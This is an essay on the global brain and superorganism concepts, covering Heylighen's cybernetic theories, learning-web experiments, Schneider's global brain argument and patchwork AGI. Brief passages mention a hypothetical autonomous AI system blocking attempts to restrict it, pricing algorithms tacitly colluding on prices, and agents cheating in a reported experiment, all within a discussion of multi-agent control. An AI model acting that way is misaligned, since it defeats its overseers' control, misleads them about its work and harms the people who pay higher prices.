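# The global brain and the superorganism: whether networks of people and AI systems form one intelligence, and what keeps their parts separate

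## The idea of a global brain and where it came from

The global brain is a name for the worldwide network of people, computers and AI systems, viewed as a single distributed system that processes information as a brain does. The phrase dates from the early 1980s, but the idea is much older. In his history of the subject, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Francis Heylighen calls it a metaphor for an intelligent network that nobody controls. Heylighen works in Brussels on cybernetics, the study of communication and control in complex systems, and wrote much of the modern literature on the global brain.

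Writers on the global brain often add that humanity and its machines form a superorganism, which is a group of organisms, such as an ant colony, whose members work for the group so fully that the group itself counts as an organism. Heylighen kept the two ideas apart in *The Global Brain FAQ* (2000), which he wrote for the website of Principia Cybernetica, a research project he helped to run. He called the information processes in the network the "mind" of the system, and people with their tools, buildings and cars its "body". The distinction is easy to lose. *The Global Brain as a Model of the Future Information Society* (Heylighen, 2017) presents the network as a nervous system for Earth's social superorganism, and this description assumes that the body exists. Evidence that the network thinks, in the sense that it solves problems and reaches decisions that no member reached alone, is not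 yet evidence that it lives as one body.

Heylighen (2007), in *The Global Superorganism*, analysed markets as control loops, of the same general kind as the one that keeps a body at a steady temperature. Suppose a mine floods and copper runs short. The price rises, so builders who have never heard of the flood use less copper, and other mines dig more because they can profit from it. These responses narrow the gap between supply and demand until the price falls again, although no person or committee is in charge.

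A market processes information, but that does not make it an organism. A copper mine owner digs for profit and will switch to tin if tin pays better, and a builder trades in dozens of markets at once without belonging to any of them. Heylighen's criterion for a living system is that it produces its own components, and he thinks only global society as a whole properly meets it. On his view countries and corporations fail the test, so the copper market surely does too.

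### Four strands of history

Heylighen sorts the history into four strands, which is a convenient scheme, although he is a participant himself. Organicists see society as a living body, encyclopedists want a universal store of knowledge, and emergentists expect a higher level of consciousness. The fourth strand, evolutionary cybernetics, is his own, and he presents it as correcting the faults of the others.

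The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, a leading organicist, argued in *The Principles of Sociology* (1876–96) that societies share several traits with animals. Both grow, their parts become more different as they grow, and those parts come to depend on one another. Ironworkers stop when miners supply no materials, much as the heart stops soon after the lungs do. Citizens do not touch one another as cells do, but Spencer answered that language does for a society what nerve signals do for an animal.

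Spencer described society as a living body with something like nerves, but he did not give it anything like a mind. Many of his successors dropped this limit. He argued that in the higher animals, feeling is concentrated in the nervous system, and the rest of the body serves it. In a society, every member can be happy or miserable, and there is "no social sensorium", no place where the whole feels anything. He concluded that a society exists for the benefit of its members and has no claims of its own against them.

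The claim about the body is much closer to literal for ants. In *The Ant-Colony as an Organism*, a lecture prepared for the Marine Biological Laboratory at Woods Hole in 1910, William Morton Wheeler argued that the colony is a true organism. It acts as a unit, defends itself and usually resists fusion with other colonies. The queen, males and virgin females correspond to the germ line, the cells through which an animal passes on its heredity, and the sterile workers correspond to the rest of the body. A colony can last thirty or forty years, although its workers live three or four at most. Wheeler also counted human society as a real organism, but the evidence he presented came from ants. The biologist Gregory Stock later argued in *Metaman* (1993), a popular book, that technology ties people into a global superorganism, and he compared the spread of railways and communication networks to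 that of arteries and nerves.

Encyclopedists arrived at the idea of a global brain by trying to organize the world's knowledge. Diderot and d'Alembert tried to put the knowledge of their age into one *Encyclopédie* (1751–72). By the end of the nineteenth century there was too much for one work, and the Belgian Paul Otlet began designing systems of linked documents. In 1935 he imagined a reader in an armchair calling up any passage on a personal screen. H. G. Wells gave the idea a name in *World Brain* (1938). He wanted a permanent world encyclopaedia that everyone could use, with a large staff to keep its index up to date, and he expected the shared understanding it created to bring world peace.

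Wells's brain was essentially a centrally managed memory. The World Wide Web, which dates from 1991, has no central manager. Heylighen thinks Wikipedia has come close to what Otlet and Wells wanted but is still far from an active, autonomous global brain.

The emergentists wanted the global brain to be more than a memory. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest, held that evolution raises complexity and consciousness together. He expected the noosphere, a global network of thoughts and communications, to follow the biosphere, and the earth to acquire in time "a single thinking envelope". The Vatican suppressed these views, and his major works appeared only after his death in 1955. Peter Russell, a British physicist with an interest in Eastern religions, simplified the idea in a 1982 book and coined the expression "global brain" for it. He hoped that meditation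 and similar techniques might help people worldwide move towards a deeper unity.

In the 1990s the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress applied Russell's vision to the internet. He argued that a brain has 10 billion neurons, the earth has almost 10 billion people, and complex systems tend to jump to a new level of organisation once they have enough parts in fast enough contact. Heylighen points out that the usual estimate for the brain is nearer 100 billion neurons, so the numbers don't match. Even if they did, the argument would not explain how or why the new level would arise.

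Evolutionary cybernetics tries to explain how separate systems become parts of a larger one. Its main concept is the metasystem transition, the step by which separate systems come under shared coordination, as single cells did when they formed multicellular animals. The Russian-American computer scientist Valentin Turchin introduced the concept in *The Phenomenon of Science* (1977). He predicted that humans would take the same step by connecting their nervous systems directly.

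In Darwinian theory, it is hard for individuals to evolve into a superorganism because free riders, who take the benefits of cooperation and contribute nothing, do better than cooperators. Cells and ants have mostly solved this problem. Humans waver between solidarity and selfishness, so Heylighen concluded that humanity could not yet count as a superorganism. In Principia Cybernetica's *The Social Superorganism and its Global Brain*, first posted in 1996, he compared human society to sponges and slime moulds, whose cells can live alone as well as together. By 2007 he had settled for a weaker thesis, that it is useful to model society *as if* it were an organism. This is easier to defend, but it doesn't show that society is an organism.

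In 1996 Heylighen and the American mathematician Ben Goertzel founded the Global Brain Group, which Turchin, Stock, Russell and Mayer-Kress joined. By then Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen were designing algorithms to make the web learn from its users, so researchers could build and test part of what had been a metaphor.

### The charge of totalitarianism

Rulers used the comparison between society and a body long before sociologists did. In a story that Heylighen retells, the Roman consul Menenius Agrippa calmed the rebellious plebeians by arguing that if the hands rose against the other organs, the whole body would die. Marxists distrust the comparison because they see it as an excuse for the ruling class. Free-market economists dislike it because it reduces individuals to cells subordinate to a collective.

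The comparison can support different politics. In *The Social Organism* (1860), Spencer took up the maxim that "constitutions are not made, but grow", and the historian James Elwick describes Spencer's organism as democratic, an assembly of parts that each act in their own interest. T. H. Huxley drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Administrative Nihilism* (1871). He argued that the higher the civilisation, the more each member's actions affect all the rest, and so the more a state may rightly regulate.

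Global brain researchers faced the charge of totalitarianism themselves in autumn 1989, when Turchin and the systems scientist Cliff Joslyn announced the Principia Cybernetica project on a mailing list. According to the project's own account, the most outspoken critic was Joseph Goguen, who saw words like "control", "hierarchy" and "integration" as signs of a dangerous, totalitarian ideology. He also objected to the project's search for consensus. Joslyn and Turchin replied that they meant the words in a technical sense, and that a new level of control increases a system's freedom.

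Heylighen gave a fuller answer in Principia Cybernetica's *The superorganism* (2000). He argued that the Soviet economy was a poor example of a cybernetic system because it lacked feedback. Planners sent orders down with little regard for their effects, and could not work out how many shoes the population needed. He then turned to the other nightmare, a hive in which everybody thinks alike, such as the Borg of *Star Trek*. He applied the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby's law of requisite variety, under which, roughly, a system can keep control of its situation only if its responses are as varied as the disturbances it faces. A hive of identical minds has too few responses. Even an ant colony would starve if every ant kept to the existing trails, because none would find new food when the old sources ran out. On this argument, distributed intelligence needs members who differ from one another and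 decide for themselves.

This is a good reply to one version of the fear, because it gives a reason to think that a network of identical, obedient members would be bad at solving problems. It gives much less reason to think that nobody will build one, since Soviet planners ran their economy badly for decades before it collapsed. Variety is also different from liberty, since ants that stray from the trail are useful to the colony but straying doesn't make them freer.

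Another tension in the theory is that it relies on both conformity and nonconformity. Heylighen argues that societies control free riders through conformist pressure, in which the majority imposes its norms and the free rider, usually a minority of one, gives in. But he also argues that the global brain would be intelligent because of people who do not conform. His comparison with the traffic code suggests a way to reconcile the two, since drivers who all keep to the same side of the road can still go wherever they like. This works only as long as the pressure to conform is limited to shared rules of that kind.

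### AI agents and the boundaries between them

Heylighen had human members in mind, and people naturally differ from one another. His FAQ also included "software agents", but these were programs that fetched web pages their user might like. Today, an AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps and can use tools, send messages and act on other systems. An instance is one running copy of a model, with its own instructions and its own record of what has happened so far. A swarm is a large group of AI agents, often instances of one model, that exchange messages and divide work among themselves. Ten thousand instances of one model may bring much less variety to a problem than ten thousand people with different histories, and the reply to the totalitarian charge depends on variety.

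Collective intelligence is a group's ability to solve problems together. Researchers have to measure it separately from the members' individual ability, because clever people can still perform badly as a group. Groups also do things that nobody planned. If every trader in a market follows the rule "sell when the price drops", a small dip can turn into a crash, although the rule contains nothing about crashes. The crash is an example of weak emergence, in which the behaviour of a whole follows from its parts, without any extra mind or force, but is unexpected given the rules the parts obey.

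Integration is the degree to which the parts of a network exchange information, share resources and direct one another. Two weather services that swap readings are much less integrated than two departments that share a budget and a manager.

Suppose a patient needs a knee operation. Her AI agent requests a date and a price from a hospital's agent, and approval for the payment from an insurer's agent. The three agents exchange messages for a few minutes and settle the matter. Several boundaries divide what looks from outside like one system arranging one operation.

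The subject boundary separates one mind, or one bearer of goals, from another. Suppose AI agents represent a patient who wants her knee repaired soon, a hospital that wants full operating theatres, and an insurer that wants to keep costs down. If all three agents are instances of the same model, it is not obvious whether three parties are negotiating or one model is negotiating with itself for three clients.

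Property boundaries divide the network along different lines. They separate what one party owns or may control from what another does. The hospital owns its operating theatre and booking system, and the insurer owns its funds. The patient directs her agent, but the model behind it probably belongs to a company outside the conversation.

A privacy boundary limits which information may flow from whom to whom, and on what terms. For example, a patient's insurer needs the X-ray of the knee, but it should not receive the psychiatrist's notes in the same hospital file, and it may not sell the X-ray to an advertiser.

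A security boundary is a technical limit on which parts of a network can read, change or command other parts. The patient's agent can request a slot but cannot write one into the hospital's calendar, and the insurer's agent cannot force hers to accept a cheaper operation. A network can have a privacy rule without a security boundary to enforce it, as when the rules forbid the insurer to see the psychiatrist's notes but the hospital's software lets the insurer's agent open them.

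More integration would make all this quicker. If the hospital and the insurer merged, pooled their records and ran a single agent, they could book the operation in a second. But the merger would remove the property boundary between them, and probably the security boundary too. Only a rule would then stop the insurance side from reading the psychiatrist's notes.

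## How a network of people and computers could learn and solve problems

A brain improves with practice because its connections change as it uses them. The early web's links did not change with use. In *Algorithms for the self-organisation of distributed, multi-user networks*, Bollen and Heylighen (1996) observed that the web only stored information and could not correct its own errors. It grew when designers added pages, which were often badly organised. They proposed that the web should rearrange its own links according to where its readers went.

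### The learning web

The psychologist Donald Hebb suggested that when two neurons are active in close succession, the connection between them gets stronger. The proposal adapts this rule for a learning web, in which pages take the place of neurons and every link from one page to another has a numerical strength. Readers see only the strongest links on each page.

When a reader moves from page A to page B, the frequency rule adds 1 to the link from A to B. The symmetry rule adds 0.3 to the link from B to A, on the assumption that if A is related to B, B is related to A. If the reader goes on from B to C, the transitivity rule adds 0.5 to the link from A to C, because pages two steps apart on a path are probably related too, though less closely.

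Take a reader who goes from a page called "church" (A) to "music" (B) and then to "voice" (C). These two clicks change five links:

| Link | Rule | Added strength |
|---|---|---|
| church → music | frequency | 1 |
| music → church | symmetry | 0.3 |
| music → voice | frequency | 1 |
| voice → music | symmetry | 0.3 |
| church → voice | transitivity | 0.5 |

The link from "voice" back to "church" gains nothing, because symmetry applies only to steps the reader took. Bollen and Heylighen considered the values 0.5 and 0.3 largely arbitrary.

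If a second reader takes the same path, the link from "church" to "voice" will have gained as much strength as it would from one direct click. Once it is strong enough to appear on the "church" page, readers can use it to skip "music". Some suggested links are poor, such as one from "cat" to "cheese" created by a path through "mouse", but these will sink down the list if nobody clicks on them. Frequency of use thus selects among the variations that transitivity and symmetry produce.

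Together, the rules can also create links that none of them would create alone. When readers go from "father" to "house", symmetry strengthens the link from "house" to "father". If another reader then goes from "mother" to "house" to "father", transitivity links "mother" to "father".

Bollen and Heylighen tested all this on the 150 most frequent nouns in a standard collection of English texts. According to the Principia Cybernetica Web, they ran the experiment twice in 1995, for a few weeks. Every link began with a small random strength. A visitor landed on a random noun, saw the ten words with the strongest links from it, and picked the one most closely associated with that noun. The chosen word's page then offered another ten words. Each run attracted over 600 people, who made about ten choices on average before they lost interest. The symmetry rule operated only in the second run.

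The page for "mind" began with random links to words such as "table", "party" and "wife". After 600 choices across the whole network, its top three links were "thought", "idea" and "research". After 4,200, they were "thought", "idea" and "knowledge". The final network of the second run contained nine clusters of related words, including one for time ("day", "week", "century") and one for control ("authority", "power", "influence"). At least 6 of the network's 20 strongest links had gained strength from transitivity or symmetry before readers began to click on them.

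As a side effect, words with many incoming links drew more visitors, whose clicks strengthened those links further. In the first run, almost every path ended in the same cluster, and words outside it had little chance to acquire good links. Symmetry reduced the problem, because each strong link into the cluster now produced a weaker link out of it.

The clusters in the two runs overlapped by 76 per cent, although the runs started from different random strengths and had different visitors. This suggests that the network reflected something its visitors shared. Bollen and Heylighen did not consider this conclusive, and they had no control over who took part. Another weakness is that the rules never lower a strength. As the totals grow, a bonus of 1 matters less, which is probably part of why both networks almost stopped changing. A web that had run on these rules for ten years would adjust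 slowly to changes in its readers' views.

### Passing problems along

A network that links "mind" with "thought" reproduces an association that most English speakers already know. Nobody in the experiment had a problem to solve. Heylighen's later theory, challenge propagation, deals with problems directly.

*Mind outside Brain* (Heylighen and Beigi, 2018) defines a challenge as a situation that prompts an agent to act because acting would leave it better off than doing nothing. A challenge can be positive, like a tasty treat, or negative, like a poisonous snake. Many challenges are too large for one agent. An architect can design a house but not build it, so the finished plan becomes a challenge for the contractor, the carpenter and the plumber. The challenge passes from agent to agent until nothing remains to be done.

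Heylighen and Beigi illustrate the idea with an office. John takes a call from a client and recognises only the type of request, so he passes it to Ann. Ann sees that it depends on a matter Barbara is the expert on. Barbara identifies the underlying problem, Tom recommends what to do, and Jane does it. None of them could have got from the request to the solution alone. If Barbara has moved to another office and Ann can't reach her, the client gets no answer, even though everyone with the relevant knowledge still works for the organisation. Heylighen and Beigi conclude that the connections between people are part of what the organisation knows. The example is convincing even without their paper's much bolder thesis that all active matter has some form of mind.

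In *Challenge Propagation* the theory takes the form of an extension of spreading activation, the process by which activity in one part of a neural network excites the parts connected to it. Agents are the nodes, and weighted links connect them. Heylighen states the update rule in PESA Agora's *Wiring the global brain*: the weight of a link goes up whenever agents benefit from a challenge that travels along it. A simple way to write this is

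new weight = old weight + learning rate × benefit.

If the link from Ann to Barbara has a weight of 0.4, the learning rate is 0.1 and the benefit is 2, the weight rises to 0.6, and Ann will be more likely to turn to Barbara next time. Benefit is a better learning signal than the clicks in the noun experiment, which counted the same whether or not they helped the reader. But it is much harder to measure, because somebody has to decide how much a solved problem was worth, while a computer can count clicks.

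The simulations give the theory only mixed support. *Hierarchical organization versus self-organization* (2014) compares hierarchical, non-hierarchical and random networks of simulated agents, with and without propagation between agents. With propagation, the agents' average fitness, a score for how strong each one had become, rose by 10.5 in the hierarchical network, 7.9 in the non-hierarchical one and 7.0 in the random one. These gains were larger than those without propagation, but propagation also widened the differences between agents. The hierarchical network had the highest average fitness, which fits poorly with a theory of a global brain that nobody controls.

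The Global Brain Institute, Heylighen's research group in Brussels, also wrote simulation software for larger networks. By the end of 2015 its *Challprop* project had finished its first round of experiments and was planning a second. Such simulations can show that the update rule works under the conditions the programmers chose, but not whether links between real people and computers change in the same way.

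### Traces in a shared environment

Ann has to know that Barbara exists, but ants can coordinate without a plan and without ever meeting. An ant that has found food leaves a scent on its trail. Other ants follow the scent and add to it, so the trails that lead to food become the most attractive. This coordination through traces in a shared environment is called stigmergy.

Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007), argued that the internet is a nearly ideal medium for stigmergy, in which people coordinate through the traces they leave for others. When people find a good page, they often link to it, and others can follow the link. Google's PageRank algorithm uses these links to rank pages, counting both the links that lead to a page directly and those that lead to it through other pages. People who link to pages therefore help strangers decide what to read.

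On Wikipedia, the traces people leave lead to new work, whereas a ranking only sorts what already exists. For example, one person writes three sentences about a river, a second corrects the figure for the river's length, and a third adds a section on floods. Heylighen reported that a few dozen people had typically edited an article, and that they had generally never met or written to each other. The site keeps every old version, so anyone can restore a good passage that somebody deletes.

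Wikipedia has some hierarchical control, although Heylighen wrote that it works without any. Editors argue on discussion pages, and administrators can lock an article or block a user. Strangers also improve each other's code in open-source software, but most large projects have maintainers who decide which changes to accept. Stigmergy explains how so many people can contribute with so little discussion, but not how they settle serious disputes.

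He compared the strengthening of trails to unconscious learning in the brain, and the writing of articles to conscious thought. Someone with a hard problem often makes notes, rereads them and has a new idea. The notes let one part of the brain use what another part has produced. On this view, the web lets people use what others have produced in the same way.

### From shared medium to metasystem

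Animals that cross a field flatten the grass and gradually make a path. The path becomes so much easier to walk on than the long grass that they all follow it. Heylighen described this as a medium turning into a mediator, because a shared environment that began only as a product of the agents' actions now coordinates those actions.

He also uses it to connect stigmergy to Turchin's metasystem transition, in which systems come under shared coordination but continue to exist. A muscle cell in an animal, for example, still feeds and repairs itself much as a free-living cell does, but it contracts when a nerve fires.

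Heylighen's case for applying the concept to the internet begins with goods and information becoming easier to move. As this happens, each person's actions affect more people and get in their way more often. Conflict wastes effort, which creates pressure to find rules that reduce it, as traffic rules do at a crossing. In 2007 he thought the internet had grown too quickly to develop such rules, and cited information overload and cybercrime as symptoms. He expected the web to become the missing mediator by learning which documents and people to bring together.

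He found further support in the acceleration of technology, and used a model by Korotayev and colleagues to describe it. It has two equations, where N is the world's population, T is the level of technology, and a, b and c are constants:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N

dT/dt = cNT

In the model, population grows towards the number of people that technology can support, which is proportional to the level of technology. Technology advances faster when there is more of it to build on and more people to invent things. If population stays close to its limit, technology grows at a rate proportional to the square of its level, and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. Such growth would reach infinity in a finite time. The model fits world population very well from 500 BC to 1962, then fails because people began to have smaller families. Heylighen suggested that the growth had shifted from the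 number of people to their health, education and capacity to innovate. He took the acceleration to point towards a metasystem transition, and mentioned estimates of around 2040 but gave them little weight.

Acceleration is weak evidence for this conclusion, because an arms race also accelerates while the rivals stay separate. A better sign would be that people, firms and machines increasingly act on signals from a common system, as muscle cells do. Search engines and online maps are closer to this kind of evidence than any growth curve is. Even so, such coordination would not be enough to support Heylighen's further claim that society is a living system.

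### Who sets the learning signal

In the noun experiment, Bollen and Heylighen set the learning signal themselves. They decided to count clicks, fixed the size of the bonuses, and told visitors what to look for. They knew the real web would be harder, because a promising link can lead to a useless page. They considered asking readers to rate each page or, less intrusively, adding the bonus only if the reader stayed long enough or went on to another link.

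Transitivity also faced a practical obstacle. The web's protocol let a server see which page a reader had just come from, which is enough for symmetry. Transitivity also needs the page before that, so the servers would have had to agree on a new standard. In its FAQ, Principia Cybernetica considered instead using a huge central database of links and weights, with data on the browsing of millions of people, like the databases that search engines kept. This fits poorly with the idea that the global brain has no centre.

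By 2007 nobody had applied the learning-web algorithm to the web as a whole, but large companies had built the central databases. Search engines and social media feeds learn from what their users do, and the companies that own them choose what counts as success.

One objection is that such a company will optimise for itself and not for the network. If a woman wants to know how to fix a dripping tap, she might find the answer on one page in twenty seconds, or on another in a twelve-minute video with three advertisements. If the company treats time spent as a sign of quality, as Bollen and Heylighen suggested, the video will rise in the ranking, and the company will also earn more from it. The system will have learned from her behaviour but given her a worse answer.

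The company does need her to come back, so its interests overlap with hers. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) argues more generally that technologies survive if they are useful to their users. That argument works well for tap repairs, because she will notice if the tap still drips, but less well when users can't tell that there was a better answer or would lose touch with their friends by leaving.

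A well-meaning owner would still face Goodhart's law, which the same paper discusses. Once people aim at a measure, it becomes a less reliable guide to what it was supposed to measure. For example, scientists who need a long list of publications split their results into more papers. Similarly, once links improve a page's rank, people will create links to raise it, and the ranking will contain less information about what readers found useful.

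The web can fail in these ways and still learn by the same general method as a brain. Neurons don't choose their own learning signals either, but natural selection shaped those signals to serve the whole animal, and the neurons live or die with it. A company that runs a ranking system can prosper while other parts of the network do badly, so its signal doesn't necessarily serve the whole network.

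### People and AI together

The idea of the global brain now competes with that of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system rewrites its own programs, becomes more intelligent, and uses that intelligence to improve itself again. In his August 2026 paper, Heylighen argued that this process was unlikely to produce a revolution on its own. He thought intelligence was more likely to grow through a network in which people and AI exchange data, insights and suggestions, and make up for each other's limitations.

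One of his reasons is that extra computing power helps most with well-structured problems such as proofs, programming and chess. It helps less with societies, markets and the weather, because small disturbances can change the outcome and much of the relevant information doesn't exist. For example, crime statistics may show roughly where burglaries are likely, but reasoning about them won't reveal who will commit one on a given day.

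He also argues that AI advanced so quickly because people had spent millennia writing down their experience. AI systems have now absorbed most of that text, so more training on it should bring smaller gains. New knowledge has to come from observation and experiment, and a system that works only on its own code learns nothing new about the world.

The argument is a strong case against a machine that could learn everything just by thinking, but a weaker case that AI needs people. An AI system that controls telescopes, sensors or laboratory robots can also collect data, and can use each improvement in its programs to design better experiments. Heylighen claims that no AI could do this work alone, and cites two case studies in which AI agents did significantly worse than people at open-ended research. Those results apply to the agents tested, and later agents may do better.

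He would also keep people in the network because they supply its goals. Living things have to keep themselves alive, and he thinks their values come from this need. Current AI systems have no such need, so on his account they can't meaningfully choose goals of their own. For example, an AI system might run every experiment in a cancer laboratory, but people would still have to choose curing cancer as the goal.

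## Arguments that linked AI systems will form one larger intelligence

Heylighen would keep people in the global brain because he thinks only they can supply its goals. In *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024), the philosopher Susan Schneider also expects people to be part of it, but she thinks it may develop goals that nobody gave it. Her argument has four premises:

1. AI keeps getting more capable, until at least one system is "hyperintelligent".
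2. One or more hyperintelligent systems are a global brain, with an integrated presence across the world's internet that includes, or works with, the leading apps and search engines.
3. People connect to this system and become two-way nodes, which send it information and respond to what comes back.
4. If the first three premises hold, the connected people are part of a global brain.

It follows that connected people will be part of a global brain. Schneider thinks the first and third premises are already true. She finds the second hard to establish, but when she finished the paper in January 2025, she expected it to become true within five to ten years, barring surprises. She does not separately defend the fourth, which is the weakest.

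The word "hyperintelligent" covers more than superintelligence, which outperforms people at everything. It also covers what Schneider calls savant systems, which work across many subjects and are far better than people at some tasks but worse at others. Her main example of a savant system is the chatbot. GPT-4 outscored about 90 per cent of candidates on the American law school admission test, but such models also invent facts and tend to agree with whatever the user already believes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists more recent feats that further support the premise, such as moving a 500,000-line codebase from one programming language to another in under two weeks.

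### What counts as a global brain

Schneider's working definition of a global brain is a hyperintelligent artificial system with five features:

1. It is a complex adaptive system.
2. It draws on a significant amount of internet content, such as Wikipedia, news sites and social media.
3. It has many of the abilities of a human brain, such as attention, memory, prediction and face recognition.
4. It includes nodes, which can be data centres, sensors, cameras or people.
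5. Either it sets goals and acts on them by itself, or an organisation controls it.

A complex adaptive system, such as an economy, has many parts that learn and adjust to one another. Nobody directs all of them, so the whole can reorganise itself and is often weakly emergent.

Schneider calls a global brain "leashed in" if an organisation controls it and "autonomous" if it acts on its own goals. For example, a government's worldwide system for detecting new diseases would be leashed in while officials decided what it did. It would be autonomous if it began to pursue a goal no official had set and blocked attempts to restrict it. Schneider allows for mixtures of the two, and she doesn't claim that either kind would be conscious.

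The fifth feature excludes very little, because most large computer systems have an owner. But it would exclude a network with neither an owner nor goals, and the self-organising web that Bollen and Heylighen proposed could have been one. Such a web might fit Heylighen's idea of a global brain but not Schneider's definition.

Her main candidate is Alphabet, the company that owns Google. Its search engine, email, maps and documents share data and AI models, and adjust to each other in real time. Schneider also says that centralised goals and decisions guide such services. This partly conflicts with the first feature, because the more Alphabet's managers decide how the services fit together, the less the system organises itself. The two features can coexist, since an economy with a central bank is still a complex adaptive system, but close integration inside one company may only mean that the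 company is well run.

Alphabet's engineers could test the second premise by cutting the links between services and measuring what each could still do. If search, maps and email worked almost as well apart, there would be little reason to call them one intelligence. Schneider mentions that measures of integration exist but doesn't apply one.

She is also unsure whether a global brain exists because governments may run secret "shadow megasystems" that draw on data from the public ones, and outsiders can't tell how capable or integrated the secret ones are. This is a fair reason for doubt, but it also means that public evidence could never show that there is no global brain, so the premise is testable only for systems that someone can inspect.

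### What the parts lose

When parts form a whole, they lose some of the freedom they would have had separately. Schneider calls this dissolvence, a term she takes from Bernard Testa and Lemont Kier. For example, ten light switches that can each be on or off have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings. If an electrician wires them so that they always match, they can move only together, and just two settings remain.

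Schneider gives the example of an animal's cells, which can't act as freely as single-celled organisms. In return, the animal processes information more efficiently than the cells could separately. She thinks a global brain might develop through repeated cycles of this kind, either because its designers want efficiency or because complex systems tend that way.

For people, the loss is harder to count. Someone who learns a language has to follow its grammar, but can then say far more than before. When many drivers follow the same navigation app, their routes become less independent of one another, but each driver can reach places she would never have found without it. Dissolvence is a loss of independence that need not reduce anyone's options overall. Too much of it would still harm the system itself if Heylighen is right that a network needs variety.

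### Whether a two-way link makes someone a part

Schneider's third premise is about people who both send and receive information, unlike nodes that only send it, such as a camera filming a beach. She argues that this doesn't require a brain implant. A social media app records which posts a user lingers on and chooses the next ones accordingly. Those posts affect what the user thinks and does, which the app records in turn, and many people are in this kind of feedback loop.

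But a feedback loop with a system isn't enough to make someone part of it. A woman turns her thermostat up when she is cold and down when she is warm. She and the heating system respond to each other, but she isn't part of the heating system. A reader's angry letters may change what a newspaper prints, and the newspaper may change his opinions, but he isn't part of the newspaper either.

Schneider could answer that a global brain includes its nodes by definition, and that a node is anything that supplies sensory input or computes a function for the system. These definitions would make the fourth premise true, but they would also make the woman part of her heating system. The conclusion would mean only that people exchange information with very capable AI, which nobody disputes.

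She could also point out that a newspaper responds slowly to its readers as a group, whereas an app responds to one user within seconds. But speed can't be the whole answer, because two tennis players respond to each other in under a second and are still separate.

Dissolvence suggests a better criterion. A person is more plausibly part of a larger system if her link to it restricts what she does in ways that serve the system, and if the system would work worse without her. Someone who spends all day correcting an AI system's mistakes, under its direction, is a better candidate than someone who uses it to check the weather. Researchers could test a social media app's influence by giving a random group of its users a feed in date order. If their opinions and habits stayed much the same as other users', the app's influence would be too weak to make users part of a larger system even in this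 modest sense.

Schneider separately asks whether a connected person's mind extends into the network, and thinks the case for this would be stronger with brain implants than it is with phones.

### Nobody in charge, and no clear edge

Worries about controlling AI usually concern one superintelligent system, but in 2023 Schneider and Kyle Kilian raised the problem of controlling many systems that act together, which they call the megasystem control problem. Companies and governments build AI systems separately, often to compete with each other, and users try to subvert them. A company can test its own chatbot and correct its faults, but no company or government has the authority to control what all the chatbots do together. Schneider compares testing chatbots one at a time to studying a single bird to explain how a flock moves.

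Her evidence includes an OpenAI experiment in which AI teams playing hide-and-seek learned to stockpile objects. This is weak evidence, since the researchers had set the teams against each other in a small simulated world. Pricing algorithms are a better example. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) cites economic research in which such algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level by watching the market, without communicating. Each algorithm could pass a test on its own while customers still paid too much. Groups of agents can also split in ways that nobody planned. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, wrote that among 100 agents working on mathematics, some cheated and others reported it.

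The megasystem control problem is the most persuasive part of Schneider's paper, and it doesn't require a global brain. A traffic jam is also beyond any driver's control, but nobody thinks it has a mind. *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion without her premises, arguing that it isn't enough to make models well behaved one at a time.

The other problem Schneider raises, the network identification problem, causes more trouble for her own argument. Suppose a weather app sends a user's location to an advertising network, a company that predicts traffic, and a government agency the user has never heard of. Each uses the data for a different purpose and combines it with data from other apps. The user may be connected to one large system or to several overlapping ones, and even experts may be unable to tell where any of them begins or ends. Schneider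 concludes that people may not know how many global brains they are nodes in.

Something can be real without an exact boundary, as the Alps are. But showing that a person is part of a system requires identifying the system well enough to say what would be outside it. Overlapping membership also weakens the comparison with a brain, because a neuron normally belongs to one brain, whereas a person can belong to a choir, a company and a political party at once. Networks that share members look more like these groups than like brains. Traceable identifiers for AI agents could settle some questions of membership, but not when someone wants to hide the connection.

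### General intelligence from a patchwork of agents

Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind make a claim about what AI systems could do, and say much less about whether people are part of a larger whole. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any task that people routinely perform. Their patchwork AGI hypothesis is that AGI may first appear in a network of agents that have complementary skills but individually fall short of it. *The gathering swarm* (2025), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, had suggested much the same a few months earlier.

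In one example, four AI agents prepare a financial report. Agent A plans the work and asks agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts figures such as revenue from the filings, and agent D writes and runs code to find trends in them. Agent A then turns the results into a report that none of the four could have produced alone.

Bullard (2025), in *Exploring Cooperation & Alignment*, uses "coalitional skill games" to analyse groups of this sort. In the simplest of these games, each agent has a set of skills, and a group can do a task if its members' combined skills include all those the task requires. The four agents together have the searching, extraction, analysis and writing skills that the report requires. In this precise sense, a group can do what no member can do alone, without having a group mind. The analysis assumes that agents pass work to each other without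 mistakes, which real agents don't always manage.

The economic part of the argument is that the most capable models are too expensive for most jobs. Businesses therefore buy cheaper, more specialised agents and need ways to send each task to the right one. Shared protocols now let agents find and use each other's skills. If connecting agents stays expensive, the network will remain sparse and general intelligence will come later. If it becomes very cheap, the network could grow faster than the safeguards. General intelligence might also arrive suddenly, for example if someone introduced a much better program for dividing tasks among agents.

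People could still be part of the patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues would count a network as AGI in a weaker sense if the agents chose the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs, such as physical work. A plumber hired to fix a leak in a data centre would supply a skill the network lacked but have no more say over its aims than most contractors have over their clients' aims.

To recognise a patchwork AGI, they would look for a network that routinely solves problems no member can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. They accept that there may be no clear moment when one arrives, and say their framework concerns a future network, not the present one.

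A network may outperform any member working alone only because it is faster. Ten painters can paint a house in a day, while one painter needs ten days, but the group has no skill that she lacks. Some AI groups seem to be like this. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports an analysis by Toby Ord in which four agents used about twice as much text in total as one agent to do equally well, but could finish in half the time. A fair test would give the best single agent the same tools and total computing power as the network, and as much time as it needed. If the agent did as well across the full range of tasks, the network would have added speed but not generality.

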